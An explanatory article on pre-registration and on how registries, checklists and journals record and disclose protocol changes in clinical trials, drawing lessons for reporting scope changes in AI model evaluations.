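# Pre-registration and the reporting of scope changes in AI evaluations

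## What does it mean to fix an evaluation in advance?

Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped plan of a study before collecting its data. It is routine in medicine, where leading journals have refused since July 2005 to publish unregistered clinical trials. It later spread to psychology, and more recently to the testing of AI models. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and use a rule to score its answers. Like any study, an evaluation can depart from its plan, for example because money runs short, a developer withdraws a model, or the scoring rule turns out to mark many answers wrongly. Readers then have to work out what the published result still supports.

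### Terms from medicine and psychology

Researchers can use existing data to generate a hypothesis, or collect new data to test one they already hold. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) argued that scientists accept this distinction in principle but ignore it in practice, which makes their findings less credible. Hindsight is part of the problem, because an explanation found in the data soon feels like one the researcher had expected all along. The paper's remedy is to settle the research questions and analysis plan before observing any outcomes.

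A registry is a database that stores such plans or study records with their dates and, in many cases, their earlier versions. The help page *Preregistration* on the Open Science Framework (OSF) gives two examples, OSF's own registry and the clinical trials registry of the US National Library of Medicine. *Preregistration Essentials*, by Haber, Mellor and colleagues, describes a preregistration as a time-stamped, read-only declaration in a public registry. It adds that most registries let researchers update a plan with a note of when and how it changed, and that some let them keep it private for a period.

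How much a registration constrains a researcher depends on its contents. A sparse outline shows that a study exists, so the study can't be dropped unnoticed if the results disappoint, but it doesn't fix the analysis. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* therefore also calls for a design and analysis plan specified beforehand, a public deposit before the outcomes are known, and a report of all the planned analyses. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but without it a researcher could register ten analyses and publish only the three that worked, which would make the paper misleading even though its time stamp is genuine.

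A protocol sets out what the researchers will test, how they will test it, and how they will analyse the results. In medicine, the standard definition comes from the guideline on good clinical practice by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which also defines a protocol amendment as a documented description of a change to a protocol. Amendments are numbered and dated, and they become part of the protocol, so a trial "conducted according to protocol" is one that followed the protocol as amended.

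A deviation is a departure from the protocol in how a study is carried out. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) adopts an ICH definition that covers "any change, divergence, or departure" from the protocol's design or procedures. Most deviations in trials are unintentional, and staff commonly discover them afterwards. Evaluators who decide in week three to add a model, and write that into the protocol with a date, have amended the protocol. If a provider's servers fail and 200 answers never arrive, the evaluators have deviated from the protocol, but the protocol itself has not changed.

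Evaluators can change or depart from a registered plan without misconduct. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a step-by-step guide to planning AI evaluations, places pilot runs after registration and tells evaluators to adjust the protocol and document the changes if the pilots turn up problems. Evaluators then explain any deviations from the registered plan in the final report.

A registered report is a stricter arrangement. Researchers submit the hypotheses, design and analysis plan to a journal for peer review, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* points out that this also lets opponents of a theory agree on a fair test beforehand, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the evidence later.

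Researchers fix confirmatory analyses before seeing the results and choose exploratory analyses afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to AI research in a template. For each confirmatory analysis, researchers name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. They also say in advance how they will handle a model's refusals to answer, because dropping them, retrying them or counting them as a category can produce quite different results. Exploratory findings are welcome, but only as hypotheses for the next study, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find a striking result by chance.

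The best-known abuse of that freedom is outcome switching, which means changing a study's main measure after the study has started. According to *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments*, researchers typically do this because the new measure gives a more statistically significant result.

### Terms from AI evaluation

The vocabulary of AI testing is less settled. Early in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". In August, its notice for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) still invited comments on the definitions of "testing" and "evaluation".

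A test item is a single question or problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, which evaluators use to compare models. An evaluation suite is a larger collection of tasks or benchmarks that somebody maintains and releases together. Evaluators usually give a model each item several times because its answers vary between runs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls each attempt a "trial", but "repetition" avoids confusion with clinical trials.

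The harness is the software that gives a model the test items and tools, and collects its answers. Anthropic divides this into an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the outputs, and an agent harness, which lets the model take actions such as editing files. A test of an "agent" always tests the model and its agent harness together, so the score can change when an engineer rewrites the harness, even if the model stays the same.

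A release definition states exactly what one numbered version of a suite contains and how to run and score it. Many people will use that version, whereas a pre-registration sets the plan for one particular use of it. Evaluators can follow the release definition in full and still depart from their registered plan, for instance by testing six models when they had promised eight.

Pre-registration means something slightly different in AI evaluation than in the fields it came from. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. The description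 doesn't include public deposit, so an evaluator could satisfy it with an internal file. That would discipline the evaluator but give outsiders nothing to check.

### The six parts of scope

An evaluation's scope consists of its test items, models, repetitions, settings and budgets, scoring, and planned analyses. Evaluators can change any of these independently, and recent AI studies include an example of each kind of change.

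Test items include the different wordings of a question. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI models, specified prompt variants that the researchers never ran. Researchers can also add to the list of models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered a table of model release dates and later added entries, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 models.

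The number of repetitions often changes because something breaks. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) planned one run for each of fifteen combinations of method and test subject. One combination kept failing, and the researchers recorded it as missing after the fifth attempt.

Settings and budgets determine how a model produces its answers. They cover the standing instructions it receives (the system prompt), the randomness of its output (the temperature), and how long it may reason. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical answers, registered a test with no system prompt but ran it with a generic one-line prompt. The registration also excluded empty outputs, but the published analysis gave empty outputs from one model, GPT-5.2, a score of 4 on the omission measure.

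*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, added an unregistered comparison, labelled it a diagnostic, and kept the registered measure as the headline.

The table below shows all six parts for an invented benchmark. The benchmark consists of prompts designed to draw unsafe answers from AI models, and its evaluators run out of money partway through the evaluation.

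| Part of scope | Planned | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 600 prompts | 480 prompts |
| Models | 8 | 6 |
| Repetitions of each prompt | 5 | 3 |
| Settings and budgets | as registered | no change |
| Scoring | as registered | no change |
| Planned analyses | as registered | no change |
| Total responses | 24,000 | 8,640 |

Three cuts, none drastic by itself, leave 36% of the planned responses. This figure doesn't show which claims the cuts weaken, and losing two models weakens different claims than losing two repetitions.

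### Three questions about a change

When evaluators change an evaluation, a reader needs to know whether they did so before or after they saw results, whether they disclosed the change, and whether it alters what the result means. None of these answers determines the others.

Timing matters because people who have seen results can unintentionally steer towards the ones they like. Decisions often don't fall neatly before or after the results. The plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), an experiment with sixty trained "societies", forbade looking at outcomes until all sixty had finished, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers had therefore inspected outcomes by the time they corrected a denominator in the study's records from 1,224 to 2,448. The sixty result records did not change, and the paper reports no outcome-dependent change to the scientific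 protocol. It also acknowledges that the intended safeguard against seeing results early had failed. The correction may well be right, but readers can no longer use the dates to rule out that the results influenced it.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* describes a milder version of the same situation. The team knew that one run kept failing when they wrote down, before the last attempt, that another failure would count as missing data. The rule still bound them because they did not know how that attempt would end.

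The date of a plan also needs independent confirmation. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* states plainly that its plan was written before the main run but was not filed with a registry. Readers must trust the history of the project's own code repository, which is weaker evidence than an independent record.

Papers can disclose deviations more or less fully. *Frontier Lag* describes its main deviations in the paper and leaves the smaller ones to a time-stamped register that readers can request. This is far better than not disclosing them, though the researchers still judge which deviations are small. Disclosure lets readers judge a change but doesn't undo it.

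Whether a change alters the meaning of a result is the hardest of the three to settle. The FDA singles out "important" deviations, which might significantly affect the reliability of the data or the safety of participants, such as failing to collect the data for a main outcome. Seeing a patient slightly outside the scheduled window does not count. The *IatroBench* scoring change is also important. Under the registered rules, five of the six models pass the test of its first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). The new treatment of empty outputs is defensible, since a patient who receives a blank reply has received no help. But the finding for GPT-5.2 depends on the analysis chosen, and readers know this only because *IatroBench* also reports the registered version.

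A change can also improve a study. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that departing from a plan may let researchers avoid a flawed statistical procedure that strict adherence could lock them into. This is a fair objection to treating every deviation as a fault, but not to recording deviations. Readers need that record to judge whether a change corrected a problem or merely suited the researchers.

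### Which way a change misleads

Shrinking an evaluation makes its result noisier, but the bigger worry is that the cuts can bias the result. The direction of the bias depends on what the test is for.

On a test of ordinary capability, a developer would like a high score. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems and fails all of the 20 hardest, dropping those 20 raises its score from 60% to 75%, although the model has not changed.

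When an evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, a low score is reassuring, and a less thorough test tends to produce one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without effective elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), evaluators may underestimate abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. More reasoning effort also generally raises scores. An evaluator who saves money on elicitation or reasoning effort therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

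The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 65% in ten attempts but only about 27% in three. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. To measure reliability, they use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k increases. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts passes three in a row only about 42% of the time.

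Dropping hard items from a test of dangerous capability removes the tasks that would have shown whether the model had reached the level that worries the evaluators. The change also raises the model's percentage score, so it looks like an error on the side of caution.

For the invented benchmark, it matters which 120 prompts the evaluators dropped. If they chose at random, the remaining 480 still represent the original set. If they cut the longest prompts because those cost the most to run, and long prompts are also the most likely to draw unsafe answers, the models will look safer than they would have in the full run.

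## How do trial registries record a change to the protocol?

ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) opened to the public in February 2000, keeps every version of a trial's record with its date. Anyone can therefore check whether the trial described in a journal article matches the one the researchers registered. The record shows clearly what changed but has much less information about why, so readers usually need the protocol or the published paper to find the reasons.

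### First registration

The organisation behind a trial, called the sponsor, normally files the record. It can pass this duty to the lead researcher if that person runs the trial, controls the data and has the right to publish the results. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), the US rule known as 42 CFR Part 11, sets out the legal duties. The rule covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not phase 1 drug trials (usually the first small tests in people) or small feasibility studies of devices.

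The sponsor fills in a form with set fields, including the design, the number of participants, who may take part, the expected completion dates, and every primary and secondary outcome measure. The primary outcome is the most important measure in the protocol, and researchers usually base the size of the trial on it. The form has no field for the statistical analysis. A sponsor who registers "pain score at 12 weeks" has fixed the measure and the time, but not the statistical test or how to handle patients who drop out. If AI evaluators used a form like this, it would not record their planned analyses.

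The law gives sponsors until 21 days after the first participant enrols to register a trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), NLM's parent agency, then has up to 30 days to post the record of a drug trial, so the public may not see it until 51 days after enrolment began. By then, a trial that measures its main outcome after one week could have plenty of results, while one that measures it at 90 days would have no complete results. The leading medical journals are stricter and expect registration by the time the first patient enrols.

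If a trial tests a device that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared, NIH posts nothing about the trial until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. The registration still has a date, but outsiders may have to wait years to read it.

### The duty to update

Once a trial is on the site, the sponsor must keep its record current. The deadline for each update depends on the type of change. The table lists the main deadlines for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017.

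| Event | Deadline for updating the record |
|---|---|
| Recruitment opens, pauses or stops, overall or at one site | 30 days |
| The first participant enrols after registration | 30 days, to enter the actual start date |
| Researchers finish collecting data for the primary outcome | 30 days, with the actual number of participants |
| An ethics board approves an amendment that researchers communicate to participants | 30 days after approval |
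| The FDA approval status of a device changes | 15 days |
| Most other changes, including a new primary outcome or a new enrolment target | At least once every 12 months |
| The sponsor first submits results | At the same time |

Most of the short deadlines help patients who are looking for a trial to join. They are less useful to readers who want to judge the results, because a change of primary outcome falls under the 12-month rule unless researchers tell participants about the amendment. Suppose a trial already takes two blood tests from each patient, and the sponsor makes the second test the main outcome instead of the first. Nothing changes for the patients, so the researchers may have no reason to tell them. If the sponsor had updated the record two weeks before the switch, the public page could show the old outcome for most of a year. An AI evaluation can run in an afternoon, so a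 delay like that would last longer than the whole study.

Some institutions set a stricter rule. CU Anschutz's *ClinicalTrials.gov Tip of the Week*, a notice for researchers at a US medical campus, tells them to check the record after any amendment the ethics board approves and to enter relevant changes within 30 days. It also warns that the submission system flags neglected records as "Not Recently Updated".

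NIH staff can query apparent errors, and the sponsor then has 15 days to correct or address those in registration information and 25 days for those in results. Submitting false or misleading information can lead to civil penalties. Staff can catch an impossible date or a contradictory entry this way, but they can't detect an undisclosed change if the new entry is clear and consistent.

### Comparing two versions

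The regulation on eCFR requires NIH to keep earlier information public, so an update does not remove anything from the original submission or later ones. According to NLM, a study's information stays on the registry site after registration, and readers can open the full history of changes.

ClinicalTrials.gov shows changes to a trial's record in a Record History tab, which NLM added to a test version of the site in December 2022, according to the site's *What's New* page. The tab lists the versions of the record by date. Readers select two and click "Compare", and the page shows deletions in red and additions in green. Since June 2024, readers have been able to view the two versions merged or side by side, according to *News and Updates*.

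DataLookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026) reproduces the history page of a small study (NCT04041713) in Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, as it stood on 22 August 2026. The page listed six versions of the record. The sponsor had submitted the latest on 24 July, with changes to three sections: Study Status, Oversight and Contacts/Locations. Changes under those headings could be anything from a new telephone number to a serious delay.

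The comparison shows a delay. Before 24 July, the record listed 30 November 2026 as the date when the researchers expected to finish collecting data for the primary outcome. Version 6 lists 30 December 2027, 13 months later. The current page shows only the new date, with no sign that it changed, so readers have to compare versions to measure the delay. Even then, they can't tell from the two dates whether the study was short of patients, staff or money.

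DataLookout sells alerts about such changes, so it has a commercial interest in showing how easily readers miss them. In the four weeks to 29 August 2026, it monitored 124,600 trials that had not finished or stopped, and 6,467 of them changed in at least one of the fields it tracks. It counted 468 changes to primary outcomes and 1,037 to enrolment targets. Sponsors cut the target 606 times and raised it 422 times. The counts don't distinguish reworded outcomes from replaced ones, and they cover public changes in a registry, not undisclosed changes in a paper.

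A registry can create a new version of a record without anyone having made a decision about the trial. On one day that August, the status of 1,502 monitored trials switched to "Unknown". The registry applies this label automatically when a trial has passed its completion date and nobody has verified its record for two years. DataLookout left these switches out of its main counts, and anyone counting amendments from version histories would have to do the same.

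Researchers studying many trials can download the histories instead of clicking through each one by hand. Documentation on the website of the R Project, which provides a free programming language for statistics, describes a function that downloads the versions of a trial's record into a single table. Outsiders can then search for every trial whose primary outcome changed after enrolment began, without the sponsors' help.

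### What the sponsor adds with the results

The registration form only summarizes the protocol. The sponsor submits the full protocol and statistical analysis plan later, with the results. The standard deadline is one year after the researchers finish collecting data for the primary outcome, but a sponsor seeking FDA approval can postpone it by up to two years by filing a certificate before that deadline. Leaving aside further extensions and waivers, readers may therefore wait up to about three years after the last primary outcome measurement to see the analysis plan. They can use it to check a published paper, but it arrives too late to help them spot a problem while the trial is running.

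The sponsor must include every amendment that an ethics board has approved and that applies to all the trial's sites. The sponsor can leave out an amendment that applies to a single hospital, and may also black out personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Sponsors also report changes more directly on the results form than on the registration form. For each outcome, the sponsor states whether it was primary, secondary, otherwise specified in advance, or chosen after the fact. The sponsor also reports how many participants started and completed each arm of the trial (a group that receives the same treatment). If the researchers analysed fewer people than they assigned to an arm, the sponsor must briefly explain why. AI evaluators could report failed runs in the same way, by giving the number of runs planned, the number completed and the reason for any difference.

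The rules for planned analyses are weaker. The sponsor has to submit a pre-specified analysis of a primary or secondary outcome only if it was performed. The results tables can therefore look complete when the researchers have dropped an analysis, and a reader can find the omission only by reading the plan.

The largest gap is the lack of reasons for changes. Sponsors have to explain an update only if they suspend, terminate or withdraw the trial, in a field called "Why Study Stopped". They can halve the enrolment target or replace the primary outcome without giving a reason. The registry's help page, *How to Read a Study Record*, says only that the history shows when someone updated a record and how it changed.

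Deviations are even harder to find, because the registration form has no field for them. If nurses at one hospital measure blood pressure a week late, the sponsor has nothing to update, even if the delay affects the results. Version histories therefore record only amendments, and not all of them, since many amendments concern details that the form doesn't cover.

### Registers that ask for a reason

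PROSPERO, a register at the University of York in England, fills this gap for systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing studies on a question. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* (Booth, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked in its first year. When reviewers make a major change to their methods, they edit the record, update the review's stage, and write a revision note on what changed and why. PROSPERO publishes the note with the new version. Readers can open earlier versions, marked "Archived", through dated links.

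Systematic reviewers have a particular need to record protocol changes because the studies they analyse already exist, so they may know a good deal about the likely answer before they register. If they narrow the question after seeing which studies qualify, or add an outcome because several studies happened to report it, the change can bias the review towards a particular conclusion. AI evaluators are often in a similar position, since they may have seen a model's scores on related benchmarks before they write their plan.

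The stage field matters as much as the reason, because it shows whether the reviewers made a change before they began screening studies or after they had extracted the data. A date alone would not show this, because some reviews take weeks and others take years. ClinicalTrials.gov has no equivalent field, so readers have to work out a trial's progress from its recruitment status and dates.

PROSPERO relies heavily on the honesty of its users. One named contact for each review decides which changes are major enough to record and reports its progress. Staff check new entries for eligibility and clarity, normally within five working days, but don't review the methods. In its first year, the register also accepted reviews that were well under way, as long as reviewers had not gone beyond data extraction. Booth and colleagues acknowledged that early registration leads to many amendments while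 reviewers finalise their plans, but that late registration may defeat the purpose.

The Open Science Framework (OSF) similarly keeps the original registration and later versions available, with their dates. To update a registration, researchers revise their answers to the original form and write a justification for the changes. A vague justification such as "clarified analysis" would satisfy the form, so the value of a justification depends on what the researchers write.

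The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a minimum data set of 24 items that a trial registry should collect, including the sponsor, the sample size, the primary outcome and the completion date. This lets readers search and compare trials from registries in different countries. None of the items covers the reason for a change, so two registries can both collect the full set and still differ in how well their records explain a trial's history.

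### Who approves an amendment and who hears of a deviation

Researchers normally have to write down why they are amending a trial, even if the registry doesn't require it. Under the current ICH guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), they need an ethics committee's approval before making a substantive amendment, unless it is an urgent change to protect participants from an immediate hazard, which they can report afterwards. The ICH's standard protocol template, M11, has an amendments section where the sponsor lists each change and the reason for it.

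Nobody can approve an accidental deviation in advance, so the investigator documents it afterward. If the deviation is important, the investigator also explains it and takes steps to prevent it from happening again. The sponsor looks for patterns across sites, because a mistake that seems trivial at one hospital can undermine the trial if many hospitals make it.

*Cognitive bias modification Utilised to Rectify Errors for Depression (CURED)* (Karamanlı, Yiend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feasibility trial of a depression treatment, in which 60 adults complete either the treatment exercises or neutral ones. The research team sends any substantial change to the protocol to the ethics committee for approval and informs the sponsor before acting on it. The team records corrected typing errors and small clarifications in an amendment log, and gives every version of the protocol a number and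 a date. The researchers also promise to update the public registries promptly.

The researchers record deviations in a separate protocol violation document. For example, most of them are not supposed to know which exercises a participant received, so if a participant accidentally reveals this during a telephone call, the researcher records it there. The team will report the percentage of such cases in the trial's results, because a feasibility trial is meant to test, among other things, whether this information stays hidden. Most trials would not have this reason to publish the figure.

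An ethics committee's approval of a protocol change gives readers limited assurance, because the committee's main job is to protect participants. It may properly approve a switch between two measurements that patients already undergo, since the switch exposes them to no new risk. Readers still need to know that the switch happened and when.

### What authors have to report

Two checklists, SPIRIT 2025 for trial protocols and CONSORT 2025 for reports of completed trials, cover what researchers should write about changes. Many journals ask authors to follow them, though neither is a law.

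SPIRIT covers changes that have not happened yet. Under item 2, authors give the version and date of the protocol, and under item 5 they state where readers can find the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Under item 31, they explain how they will communicate important modifications to the people who need to know. The CURED researchers responded to this item by describing their arrangements for approval, logging and registry updates.

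*Treatment guided by cerebral oximetry in newborns receiving invasive mechanical ventilation* (Kamp, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter account of how protocol changes will be handled in a much larger trial, SafeBoosC-IIIv. The sponsor and trial manager are responsible for amendments. They will file the new protocol, send it to the lead investigator at each hospital, tell the funder if relevant, and update ClinicalTrials.gov. Staff report deviations separately, in the electronic forms they use for patient data. Neither team promises to give its reasons for a change in the registry, but the CURED team says it will document amendments in its academic publications.

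Once a trial is over, item 10 of CONSORT asks authors to report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses not specified in advance, and to give the reasons. A reader who finds a new primary outcome in the version history should therefore be able to find the explanation in the paper, although authors don't always provide one. Authors also decide which changes are important, so the registry remains a useful check on their judgement.

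### One trial from registration to published protocol

SafeBoosC-IIIv shows how these records fit together. The trial tests whether monitoring oxygen levels in the brain helps newborn babies on ventilators. Its primary outcome is the number of days a baby spends out of hospital in the first 90 days after joining. The researchers plan to include 1,610 babies, and more than 70 intensive care units on six continents have begun preparing.

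| Date | Event | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | The researchers submit the trial to ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT05907317 | The trial was on record 22 months before the first baby joined |
| 9 April 2025 | Recruitment opens | Any later change to the protocol is a change to a trial in progress |
| 11 April 2025 | The first baby joins | The first 90-day outcome will be complete on 10 July |
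| 2 June 2025 | The researchers date version 2.2 of the protocol | The protocol changed 52 days after the first baby joined |
| 17 March 2026 | A journal publishes the protocol article | The article describes version 2.2, not the version in force on the first day |

Readers of the article alone would learn that version 2.2 was current, but not how it differed from the version the hospitals started with. The researchers keep all versions on the trial's website, where readers can compare them. The article was published 11 months after recruitment began, so its publication date does not help here.

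The other dates are more useful because they show that, whatever the researchers changed in version 2.2, they changed it before any baby had completed the 90 days over which the primary outcome is measured. The sponsor and trial manager, who are responsible for amendments, also don't know which babies are in which group. The results are therefore very unlikely to have guided this amendment, and a reader can conclude this from the dates and the blinding rules without trusting anyone's account of their motives.

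The researchers will also stay blinded while they interpret the results. They will write two abstracts, one for each possibility, before they learn which group received the monitoring, so they can't adjust their interpretation to suit the treatment they hoped would win.

The article also gives two different estimates of how long recruitment will take, 36 months in one passage and 29 months, ending before September 2027, in another. The registry has a single field for each completion date and keeps the earlier estimates, so it's a better place to follow the timetable.

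The trial may still change much more. If the researchers find more money, they will continue to 3,000 babies and follow all of them to the age of two, with death, disability and cognitive scores as the new focus. They announced this second step in advance, so a jump in the enrolment target wouldn't by itself be suspicious. They also plan to publish the first step's results once all 1,610 babies have completed their 90 days. If a funder commits the money before then, the expansion can't depend on those results. If the funder waits, it might pay for the second step because the first looked promising. Readers would need the date of the funding decision as well as the version history to tell which had happened.

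## How often do trials change, and do readers find out?

In a German study, researchers changed the primary outcome in more than half of the trials examined in full, and almost none of them mentioned it in the published paper. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017, all with published results. The team downloaded each trial's registry history and compared up to four versions of the record: the first after the trial began, the last before it finished, the one current when the results were published, and the latest available. For a random sample of 292 trials, they also compared the latest entry with the paper.

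The team called a change major if researchers added a primary outcome, removed one or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Minor changes affected the details, such as measuring a result after 48 hours instead of 24. The team did not count changes to the statistical analysis, such as replacing one statistical test with another.

| Change to the primary outcome in the 292 trials | Any change | Major change |
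|---|---|---|
| The paper differs from the latest registry entry | 120 (41%) | 54 (18%) |
| The two match, but earlier registry versions differ | 41 (14%) | 13 (4%) |
| Total | 161 (55%) | 67 (23%) |

Only two of the 161 papers disclosed the change. In one, the authors said they would report some of the primary outcomes separately. In the other, they defended the new outcome as more sensitive and direct. Holst and colleagues checked only the main results paper for each trial, so they would have missed an explanation in a separate methods article, though few readers would look there.

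### What the latest entry can hide

Suppose researchers register pain at 12 weeks as their primary outcome, change the entry to pain at 6 weeks halfway through the trial, and later publish the 6-week result. A reader who compares the paper with the current registry record finds the same outcome in both and concludes that the researchers kept to their plan. Only the record's version history shows the change. In the German sample, checking the paper against the current record alone would have missed 41 of the 161 changed trials, about one in four.

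Sponsors can also edit a record after the paper is published. In 131 of the 1,746 trials, the primary outcome in the registry changed after publication, and 36 of those changes were major. Such an edit can't have influenced the paper, but it can remove a mismatch that a reader would otherwise have noticed.

Earlier researchers often didn't state which version of a registration they used. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 articles that compared plans with papers, nearly all of them in medicine. Researchers used the original registration in 29 of these articles and the most recent one in 15, but didn't state the version in 35. The pooled estimate is that 29% to 37% of studies have a mismatch in a primary outcome. An older review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, gives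 a median of 31% across 27 studies. The German figure of 55% is higher partly because it includes changes within the registry and many small differences.

The German figures also depend on judgement. Two people comparing registry versions agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When reviewers compared registry entries with papers, kappa fell to 0.46. Of the 292 papers, 48 did not state which outcome was primary. Excluding those papers did not change the main findings, but the 41% in the table is less certain than the counts from the registry alone.

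A long list of registry changes can be a sign of good record-keeping. Primary outcomes changed within the registry in 47% of industry-sponsored trials and 14% of other trials. Companies may change their plans more often, or, as Holst and colleagues suggest, they may update their records more conscientiously. The team found no significant difference between the two groups when they compared the registry with the papers.

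*Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) found a similar problem in an earlier count of trials in leading medical journals. Of 123 trials whose records had changed before publication, 31 had major changes, most often to the outcomes or the target sample size. Major changes were far more common in trials registered before recruitment (20 of 31) than in those registered later (11 of 118). Researchers who register late have less time to change the record. Some of the changes may only have filled in a blank, since 59 of the 152 trials in the full sample began with an empty primary outcome field.

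### Which changes reach the registry

In *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) examined 100 British trials paid for by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder. They read each trial's final report, protocol and registry entry, looking for changes to any part of the methods, not just outcomes. They left out administrative changes such as new staff or extra hospitals.

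Ninety of the 100 trials had reported changes, 846 in total. The average across all 100 was between eight and nine, and one trial had 42. The real total is probably higher, because several of the ten trials with no reported changes had protocol versions that differed from each other.

Researchers gave a reason for only 204 of the changes (24%). The most common reason was a recommendation from an oversight committee, followed by COVID-19, new clinical guidance and feedback from the hospitals. Poor recruitment and errors were also common. These are ordinary reasons, but nobody knows whether the 642 unexplained changes had similar ones.

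The figures for each part of the methods add up to 846 changes, of which researchers entered 180 (21%) in the registry. The proportion depended heavily on whether the WHO's minimum data set includes the part of the trial that changed.

| Part of the trial | In the WHO data set? | Changes found | In the registry | In the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Yes | 225 | 79 (35%) | 171 (76%) |
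| Outcomes | Yes | 190 | 63 (33%) | 140 (74%) |
| Treatment | Yes | 100 | 16 (16%) | 68 (68%) |
| Sample size | Yes | 26 | 10 (38%) | 20 (77%) |
| Follow-up | No | 85 | 6 (7%) | 54 (64%) |
| Safety reporting | No | 76 | 1 (1%) | 55 (72%) |
| Analysis | No | 62 | 2 (3%) | 39 (63%) |
| Randomisation | No | 30 | 0 | 20 (67%) |
| Everything else | No | 52 | 3 (6%) | 41 (79%) |

The registry showed 31% of changes to the four parts in the WHO data set, but 4% of changes to the rest. The missing fields are a more likely explanation for this gap than researchers caring more about outcomes than about follow-up visits. If researchers' priorities were the cause, the final reports should show a similar gap, but they include 74% of changes to the first group and 69% of changes to the second.

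A field on the form is clearly not enough by itself, though. Even for outcomes, two changes in three never reached the registry.

### Letters to five journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), a team at Oxford, tested whether journals catch these changes, or at least correct the record when somebody else does. In their project, *COMPare*, they checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT checklist.

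The team looked first for a protocol from before the trial began and used the registry entry if there wasn't one. If the authors had changed an outcome and declared the change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. The authors had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

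The team sent the journal a short correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

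Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Each comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours. Editors at *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more the responsibility of the people who run the registries. Both journals also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed.

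The editors of *Annals* made a more serious objection. They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They also considered early registry entries too vague or outdated to serve as a standard. The first point is right, but CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome as long as they declare it. The second has some merit. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Readers can't tell which set the researchers meant to follow, and authors can choose between such sets after seeing the data.

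In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the trial authors' replies. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one trial received a formal correction. In one of the clearer replies, the team explained that it had left assisted vaginal delivery out of the analysis plan by mistake and so had never reported it.

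Three teams apologised for not updating their registry entries to match their papers, but doing so would have hidden the discrepancy from anyone who checked only the latest entry.

Other authors disputed the standard. The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, replied that they had fixed their analysis before they learned who had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues counted this as a misunderstanding, because CONSORT asks authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. The researchers still had a point about bias, because blinded researchers can't easily pick the outcome that favours their drug. But readers can only take this into account if the paper reports the change and its date.

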